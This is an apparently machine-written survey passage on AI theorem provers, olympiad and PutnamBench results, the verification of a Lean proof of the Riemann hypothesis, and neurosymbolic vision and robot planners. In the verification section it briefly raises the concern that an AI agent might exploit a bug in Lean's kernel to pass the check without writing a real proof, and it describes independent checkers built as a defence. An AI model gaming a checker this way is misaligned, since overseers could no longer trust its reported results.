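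Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaGeometry 2, which had ten times as much training data as the original AlphaGeometry and an engine about a hundred times faster. It could solve 83% of all IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the original. The 53% is presumably a share of all the problems, including those the original could not express. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

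### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's other entry at the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof, worked in Lean and so was not limited to geometry. It combined a language model with AlphaZero, which had learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

A version of the Gemini language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Mistranslations matter much less here than in Logic-LM, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a meaningful statement. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and either result gave it a correct proof to learn from.

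For each proof state, the network suggests tactics and estimates which are promising, and the search concentrates on those. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several goals that all need a proof. In a simplified example, one tactic leads to a single goal with a 0.4 probability of success, and another leads to two independent goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The second tactic has only a 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 chance of working, so the first is better. According to an Ars Technica interview with Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, reposted in aggregoctt's *DeepMind's latest*, training rewarded each proof or disproof and penalised every step, which encouraged short proofs.

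This training was not enough for the hardest problems, so AlphaProof also learned during the competition. It generated variants of the problem it was working on, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. For the problem about factorials, a variant might be to prove only that the value is divisible by n + 1. That is easier, and practice at factoring out n + 1 would help with the full problem.

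People translated the olympiad problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved. The geometry problem brought the two systems' combined score to 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. According to Nature Asia's (2025) announcement of the peer-reviewed paper on AlphaProof, the researchers acknowledged limitations on difficult problems outside the competition style.

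### General language models as agents

By 2025, many of the leading provers had moved from choosing one tactic at a time to using a language model as an agent that plans in ordinary language, writes whole Lean files and revises them. In a typical run, the agent first outlines a proof of the theorem from several lemmas, or smaller results. It writes the placeholder `sorry` where each lemma's proof should be, so Lean can check the outline before the details exist. The agent then tries to fill each gap, uses Lean's error messages to correct mistakes, and splits lemmas that are still too hard.

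PutnamBench shows how much provers have improved. It contains formal versions of problems from the Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates in which the median score is usually zero out of 120. When the benchmark was new, its co-creator Tsoukalas (2024) wrote that existing methods had solved only one of its 640 problems in Lean. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* lists several later results, and the companies that developed Aleph and Leanstral have reported their own results.

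| Prover | Date | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several methods | July 2024 | 1 of 640 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | By September 2025 | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | By September 2025 | 86 |
| Seed-Prover | September 2025 | 331 |
| Hilbert | September 2025 | 462 |
| Aleph | December 2025 | 637 of 672 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 2026 | 587 of 672 |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 672 of 672 |

Hilbert solved 462 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, but only 88 with the weaker gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better general models. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) supports this. It gave general-purpose agents access to Lean with little more than simple connecting code, and the best set-up solved 213 problems, which would have earned third place on the leaderboard in December 2025.

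Logical Intelligence, Aleph's developer, reported 637 solutions in *Aleph prover* (2025) and the perfect score in *Aleph prover* (2026). For the perfect score, the average problem cost $74 and took about six hours, 18 lemmas, 924 lines of Lean and 2,538 calls to the checker. The hardest problems needed up to 37,061 calls, and the most expensive cost $1,469. The company raised the spending limit in stages for problems that Aleph had not yet solved, so the score reflects what is possible with a large budget rather than in a single cheap attempt.

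Putnam problems and their solutions have been public for years. Tsoukalas and colleagues left formal proofs out of PutnamBench so that models would not learn them, but a model's training data may still include solutions in English, so a new contest is a better test. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* states that the company's prover solved eight of the 12 new problems by the end of the competition in December and the other four in the following days. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12 and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

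It is not always clear how much human help such systems receive. In a discussion of one Putnam run, a member of the Lean community (2026) asked whether people had chosen the settings after seeing the problems or had kept adjusting them after failed attempts. He argued that repeated adjustment would make the result look more like a collaboration between people and AI.

The systems still differ on harder mathematics. By Mistral's account, Leanstral 1.5 solves 87% of a set of master's-level algebra problems but only 34% of a doctoral-level set. Some agents have also solved research problems. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, records that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus proved results on nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, announced in May 2026. *h1* (2026) tested the h1 prover on six problem instances from the AlphaProof Nexus paper, and it solved five at least once. The researchers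 removed the published proofs and did not tell the prover whether a conjecture was true if the original task had left that open. However, they chose problems that featured in another prover's results, so this does not show how often h1 would solve an Erdős problem picked at random.

### Olympiad gold without a proof assistant

In 2025, systems that wrote their proofs in ordinary language overtook AlphaProof's olympiad score of the year before.

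| Year | System | Form of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | Silver standard, 28 of 42 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary language | Gold standard, 35 of 42 |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini model | Ordinary language | Gold standard, 35 of 42 |
| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean | Gold standard |
| 2025 | ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean | Silver standard |

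OpenAI's model kept to the students' time limits and used no tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Nobody had to translate the problems for it. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former IMO medallists graded the proofs. Aristotle, a Lean-based system, also reached gold that year, so the results do not show that either approach is better at olympiad problems.

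In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports on the model from Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huawei also claimed a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 students achieved one. Xiaohongshu said its solutions went through the IMO's official grading and that nobody helped the model.

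The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that those solutions were graded by agents based on Anthropic's Claude, not by the IMO. These scores are weaker evidence than the two official results, but even the official results leave little room for improvement, and the olympiad can no longer distinguish the strongest systems from one another.

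Some teams now find a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument that Aristotle used to construct a Lean proof. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a version of its Astra model had produced results on ten sets of open problems. The company's statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, estimates that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation in total. The model then formalised each argument in Lean. In such cases, Lean mainly checks the argument and plays little or no part in finding it.

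### What the checker adds

A formal checker can grade millions of attempts during training without human help. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that AI could soon solve IMO problems in real time, partly because long proofs take so much work to grade: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI's gold-standard result a month later suggests that there are other ways to train a model. One is to train a second network as the grader, as MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes. The company reports that its system exceeded the gold threshold on the 2025 IMO problems and on the 2026 American olympiad. A learned grader can grade proofs written in ordinary language, but it can also accept a wrong proof, and training may then teach the prover to repeat the error.

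The guarantee that machine checking provides matters more when nobody knows the answer. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the mathematicians' own tests, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two correct. OpenAI thought six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them.

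Because checking a proof takes little compute, a prover can also be useful when most of its attempts fail. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, Lean will identify it, whereas without a checker somebody might have to read a thousand plausible proofs. Aleph's thousands of calls per problem would be impractical otherwise. However, Lean checks only the proof and receives no information about the network's weights or activations, so its check cannot show why OpenAI's model produced n + 1.

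### What it costs

A machine-checked proof is useful only if the formal statement expresses the problem correctly. Aleph found mistakes in 28 of PutnamBench's 672 statements, or about 4%, even though people had written and cross-checked them. Staff at Aleph's developer confirmed each correction, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. Agents still depend on people for much of the work of writing formal statements. *LEAP* (2026) describes a Google framework for running general language models as agents in Lean, and people wrote the formal versions of its olympiad and Erdős problems.

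Formal proofs also take more work because Lean requires the routine details that mathematicians leave out. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss, an agent from Math, Inc., needed about 200,000 lines to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Checking can also take too long. On the one Erdős problem that h1 failed to solve, every attempt ran into Lean's time limits.

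The finished Lean file may be hard to learn from. AxiomProver proved the main theorem of *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) from its statement alone, but the mathematicians then had to work out the ideas behind the code before they could explain the proof. A written account can also differ from the code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen and colleagues found this with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

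## What a machine-checked proof establishes

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs on two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's model.

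Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The code is nearly seven times as long as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which Hales (2026) puts at 2.5 million lines in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In the note, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the general approach but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

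The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … The sum is finite only if the real part of s is above 1, but a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes below x can grow only slightly faster than the square root of x.

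### A check for each way to fail

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote, in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions are whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for Alpöge's proof and, on 21 November, certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which coordinates work on the library, endorsed the certificate.

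Compiling the files is the most basic check, because Lean reports an error if a file is missing or a step in a proof fails. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without an error. Dozens of other people compiled them with identical results, so the outcome did not depend on one person's computer. But few people have the hardware for projects of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He made no claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

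A Lean file can compile without proving anything, because the placeholder `sorry` triggers only a warning and an author can declare the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` uses. For Alpöge's main theorems, it listed only Lean's three standard axioms, which Mathlib also uses. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one makes related objects equal when a proof groups them together. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte by byte. This ruled out an altered library, such as one with a different definition of the zeta function.

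The code could still contain a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described long before anyone had a proof. The statement is that, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. (The exception for 1 is a formality. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it.) The communities wrote a file containing this statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement, rather than an easier one with the same name.

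Lean files can also run code while they compile. Malicious code could delete a user's files or interfere with the check, so Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine. The communities exported the Riemann proof to a file that contains no executable code and ran several checkers on that file.

They used several checkers because the kernel itself could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that this became a pressing concern in 2026, when AI models had become good at finding such bugs and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do so without being asked. Programmers have written independent checkers in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one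 is unlikely to be in another. One of them, nanoda, accepted the full export in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate run at the University of Waterloo, in which nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations and found no errors.

Even independent checkers would all accept a false proof if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Breitner's checker con-leche and another called con-ron each address this risk with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem. These proofs assume that set theory is sound, as most of mathematics does.

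Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that Sutherland put the chance of a hidden problem at approximately zero, which seems fair. The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that check was still running on 22 November. This matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model found the proof. This is not a serious weakness, because the verdicts came from the checkers rather than from Claude's opinion, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.

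### Which hypothesis

The communities certified only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's note went further, and his claims have different levels of support.

| Claim | Functions it covers | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The zeta function | Proof in Lean, which the communities certified |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for example, the primes that end in 7 | Proof in Lean, which Sutherland and Rubinstein checked but the communities' certificate does not cover |
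| Extended Riemann hypothesis | A wider family | Alpöge expected to prove it "with more time" |

The machine checks were the same for the generalised hypothesis. The main difference is that fewer people have vouched for its formal statement. Rubinstein presents the Lean theorems and explains why they express the intended claims, so other specialists can judge for themselves.

### When the statement is the hard part

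The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because its formal statement fits on one line and experts had examined it in advance. But even a short statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement compiles in Lean, but it is false and cannot be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

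A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous. Suppose somebody required the numbers to be positive but accidentally also required a = b. The resulting statement would be true and fairly easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof, but the statement would not be Fermat's Last Theorem.

Longer statements leave more room for such mistakes. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

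Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one the paper advertises. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

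People can accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and still disagree about whether it answers the question originally posed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. According to Scientific American, OpenAI claimed that it does not, because the equations can make a fluid's speed infinite at some points, and had certified the proof in Lean. Hales describes the theorem as blowup "with forcing", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid.

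Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem accepts a breakdown with a force if the force is smooth at all times. But a force gives whoever constructs the proof something extra to design. A breakdown without a force would be a stronger result, showing that the equations can fail on their own. Lean can confirm that the force meets the conditions in the formal statement, but people have to judge whether those conditions match Fefferman's and whether his version addresses the question they wanted answered.

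A proof checked in Lean also doesn't establish who deserves credit for the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own, stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof.

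### A proof that nobody yet understands

Mathematicians do know the outline of the Riemann proof. nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into three steps:

1. Certain sums over the primes up to x stay below a bound only slightly larger than √x, throughout long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero with real part above ½ would push those sums past the bound, so no such zero exists.
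3. The zeros form mirror-image pairs around ½, so none has a real part below ½ either, apart from the negative even integers.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with Claude and two other AI tools, derives the Riemann hypothesis from a bound of this kind. But it reduces the bound to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean code does prove the bound, so only a proof that people can follow is missing.

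IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge also has, by his own admission, a limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He had said there was no written paper because it would be 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

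For some, this means there is no proof yet. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it has to give them insight. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes interviews, all from before the announcement, about how mathematicians would react to a Lean-checked but incomprehensible proof of the hypothesis. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count an unreadable Lean file as a proof for himself. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, thought a proof nobody understood at first would still be a major achievement, and that researchers could study it piece by piece.

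This disagreement is partly about what "proof" means. Ken Ono pointed out in the same interviews that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Their conclusions now hold whether or not anybody understands why. De Toffoli and Duede themselves note that mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, so on correctness alone the Lean proof is better than most.

The objection is stronger as a claim about what mathematicians wanted from a proof. Most of them already believed the hypothesis, so confirming it adds less than new ideas would. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* cites Hector Pasten's view that a correct and understood proof would be like a Rosetta Stone, completing a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. A correct proof that nobody understands does not complete that dictionary. The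 Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the solution but called AI's role in it "slightly unsatisfying", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

Mathematicians may still come to understand the proof. Daniel Litt, another of the interviewees, distinguished a proof that nobody has explained well from one too complicated to read in a lifetime. Alpöge suspects that most of his material is unnecessary, and a shortened version of the Lean proof appeared within five days. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes an encouraging precedent, in which OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis in October and Maksym Radziwiłł said a few weeks later that he had reduced the argument to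 half a page. But a clearer proof is not guaranteed. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, has had a computer proof since 1976, and Terence Tao noted in the interviews that it still has no conceptually clear one.

### Explicit steps without an explanation

A formal proof can also spell out every step of a neural network's computation without explaining it. If the delivery vehicle's network scores an object 0.90 for "pedestrian", a program could write out every multiplication and addition behind that score as a formal proof, and a kernel could check it. A single layer that connects 1,000 units to another 1,000 would need a million multiplications. The proof would establish that this image and these weights produce 0.90, but reading it would help someone understand the network no more than reading the list of weights.

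A useful explanation needs intermediate results that mean something to a person. In nasqret's outline, a reader can see how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound without knowing how to prove the bound, and Lean has checked that step separately. For the network, the equivalent might be that one group of activations responds to legs and that this group raises the score for "pedestrian". A prover could check the second claim from the weights alone.

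The first claim is harder to check because it needs a formal definition of "legs". The Riemann proof could be compared with a definition of the zeta function that experts had already examined, but nobody has written an equally precise definition of a leg or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

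## Vision systems and robots that deduce and plan, 2022 to 2026

A robot that reasons about cups depends on a neural network to locate them because it has no formal definition of a cup. Since 2022 that network has often been a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. These models can label many kinds of object without new training, and researchers have connected them to programs, rules and planners.

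### Programs that call vision tools

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, give the example of a photograph of two children and eight muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Their system answers in three steps:

1. Codex, a language model trained on code, receives the question and a description of the available functions, but not the photograph.
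2. It writes a short Python program that finds the muffins, finds the children, counts both and divides.
3. The Python interpreter runs the program. Each call to the function `find` runs a pretrained object detector. The detector returns eight muffins and two children, and the program calculates 8 // 2 = 4.

Other functions estimate depth, check whether an object has a certain property, or query a language model, for example about whether a drink contains alcohol.

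Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, described a similar system, VisProg, a few months earlier. To decide whether a small truck is to the left or right of people wearing helmets, its program locates the people, crops the picture to one side of them, and uses a question-answering network to check whether the crop contains a small truck. VisProg scored 2.7 percentage points higher on GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs, than the same network did when given the whole question.

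The table compares ViperGPT's accuracy (%) with the best results that Surís and colleagues list for other systems.

| Task | ViperGPT | Best other system without training for the task | Best system trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCO) | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| Multi-step questions (GQA) | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |

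Writing programs clearly helped with locating objects, but the other gains were small, and trained networks did better on all three tasks.

Surís and colleagues write that their approach guarantees faithful explanations, because the program actually computes the answer. The program does show the steps that produced the answer, but the facts it starts from can be wrong. If the detector misses a muffin, the program calculates 7 // 2 = 3 without signaling an error. The program itself can also be wrong. The double slash discards remainders, so nine muffins would also give four each, with one left over. The accuracy scores do not separate these two kinds of error, but a person can tell which occurred by checking each intermediate result.

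Later work has also tried to improve the vision tools. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) uses programs written by DeepSeek-V3 to train the networks that those programs call. Training starts with programs that make one network call and gradually increases to four calls, much as the Concept Learner began with simple questions.

### Rules built from images

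ViperGPT writes a new program for every question. Concept-RuleNet, which Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, designed for classifying images, writes its rules once and reuses them:

1. A vision-language model lists the visual features of some training images from each class.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the lists and the class names to propose symbols, which are short descriptions such as "rows of crops".
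3. It joins up to three symbols with "and" to make a rule, for example that rows of crops and green areas indicate farmland. It also rates how plausible each rule is, and the system keeps those above 0.7.
4. For a new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each symbol is present. A rule's score is that of its weakest symbol, and a class's score is that of its best rule.
5. The system averages this score with the vision-language model's direct estimate for the class.

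In one example, the direct estimates for a basophil, a type of blood cell, were 0.48 for "basophil" and 0.52 for "eosinophil". The rules gave "basophil" 0.95. With equal weights, its final score is (0.48 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.715, so "eosinophil" could score higher only if its own rules gave it more than 0.91.

The main baseline was Symbol-LLM, which proposes symbols from the class names alone. The table gives accuracy (%) with LLaVA-1.6 as the vision-language model.

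| Images | Direct answer | With Symbol-LLM's rules | With Concept-RuleNet's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 10.1 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Skin conditions | 36.7 | 38.2 | 48.7 |
| Satellite, UC Merced | 38.7 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Satellite, WHU | 27.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Plants and animals | 61.3 | 61.3 | 63.5 |

The rules helped, but not enough to make the system useful for medicine. There are eight classes of blood cell, so random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. In 2023 Jiancheng Yang and colleagues, who compiled the blood-cell dataset, reported about 96% accuracy for an ordinary network trained on it.

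Sinha, Xiong and colleagues examine badly chosen symbols more closely than any other error. One of Symbol-LLM's rules for basophils mentions an allergic response, which basophils do take part in but which a picture of a single cell can't show. For dense housing, Symbol-LLM proposed "high demand for housing", which a satellite image can't show either. Starting from real images cut the share of symbols missing from the pictures by up to half.

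No theorem prover or solver checks the rules. The paper calls step 3 "entailment", but a language model assigns the score. Relying too heavily on the rules also lowered accuracy. With another model, InstructBLIP, accuracy on the UC Merced images rose from 41.3% without rules to 57.3% when the rules had a weight of 0.7, but fell to 48.0% at a weight of 0.9.

### A planner for household tasks

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, use stricter logic. Their agent does chores in simulated homes, and it describes actions in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation that works much like STRIPS. In simplified form, the action of putting an apple in the fridge is:

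- **Preconditions:** the robot is holding the apple, it is at the fridge, and the fridge is open.
- **Facts to delete:** the robot is holding the apple.
- **Facts to add:** the apple is inside the fridge, and the robot's hand is empty.

The agent can take action a only if all the action's preconditions are in s, the set of current facts, or pre(a) ⊆ s. The action removes the facts in del(a) and adds those in add(a), so the new set of facts is s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

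The agent first explores, using a vision-language model to propose facts from each image and choose where to look next. A separate program accepts that an object is in or on something only if this is observed from several viewpoints or the robot confirms it, such as by picking the object up. Once the agent has the facts needed for the goal, a language model writes a plan, and the PDDL rules block any word that could not be part of a permitted action. Suppose the fridge is closed, no "put" action is possible, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "put", 0.2 to "open" and 0.1 to "go". Blocking "put" raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. A tree search then compares possible plans by how close they come to the goal.

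The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in two simulators. ALFWorld is harder because its tasks usually need more steps and more searching.

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Full agent, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| The same 27-billion model, with rules but no search | 98.5 | 32.3 |
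| The same 27-billion model, with search but no rules | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| The same 27-billion model, choosing each action from an image | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, choosing each action from an image | 91.0 | 50.8 |

On ALFWorld, neither the rules nor the search helped much alone. Perception errors caused most of the remaining failures. On average, the agent failed 4.5% of tasks because it had missed or mislocated an object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop, and 1.0% after it had a usable set of facts.

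The agent also receives its action rules in advance and takes its goals from the benchmarks' symbolic descriptions, so it does not have to interpret a spoken request. Like the first version of Shakey, it carries out the finished plan without checking its progress. That is reasonable in a simulator where actions have predictable effects, but a real robot's actions can fail, for example if it drops the apple.

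Albinhassan and colleagues prove that every plan is executable according to the PDDL rules. This guarantee holds in the simulated home only if the rules are correct and the agent has identified the right objects. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought broader assurance through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, announced in 2022. It wanted hybrid systems that stay reliable under disturbance or attack, behave predictably and come with evidence about their safety. The proposed test was a system that surveys a busy city without human help and builds a picture of what is happening there. A high success rate on simulated chores is far from enough to meet those aims.

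### A planner against an end-to-end model

The main alternative to a planner is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with π0, an open VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. A simulated arm had to play Towers of Hanoi with coloured blocks, moving a stack from one platform to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

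The hybrid learned from 50 stacking demonstrations, none of them a complete game. A solver worked out the preconditions and effects of each action from these demonstrations. During a game, an object detector locates the blocks, a standard planner chooses the moves, and a small network trained for each action controls the arm. The researchers trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

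| Measure | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99.0% | 87.0% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

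The hybrid's advantage over π0 in the three-block games came mainly from more reliable movements rather than from planning. If each of the seven moves succeeds independently at the single-move rate, π0 should finish 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of games and the hybrid 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%, close to the actual scores. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to poor movements. A correct plan could not compensate for a 59.6% success rate on single moves.

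Games with four blocks are a better test of planning. By the same calculation, π0 should still have won about 12% of them, but it won none, apparently because it repeated the moves for three blocks. The hybrid could plan for a fourth block because its rules applied to any number of blocks.

The 80-fold difference in training energy amounts to only a few dollars' worth of electricity, since the larger figure, 68.5 MJ, is about 19 kilowatt-hours. The roughly tenfold difference in energy per game matters more for a robot that runs all day on a battery.

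Towers of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well. The rules are fixed, there are only four kinds of block, and the researchers could train a detector to recognise exactly those blocks. People had also labelled the transitions between states in the hybrid's demonstrations. Assembling a known product in a factory has some of these features, but tidying an unfamiliar kitchen has almost none. The comparison also covers only one VLA. That model's standard training script applied an unnecessary conversion to the data, though the researchers report that removing it did not change the overall pattern.

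Several groups have since combined planners with vision-language-action models (VLAs). *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a system that breaks an instruction into steps with preconditions and gives the VLA one step at a time. On a real arm, it completed 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% for an ordinary VLA. *SkipVLA* (2026) reports that replacing some of a VLA's steps with classical planning reduced the energy used in successful trials by 29.1% for one model and 52.4% for another. These were simple pick-and-place tasks on a real robot, with 20 trials each. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still describes VLAs as brittle in long procedures, and adds explicit graphs of the steps for clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments.

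### Why mathematics is ahead

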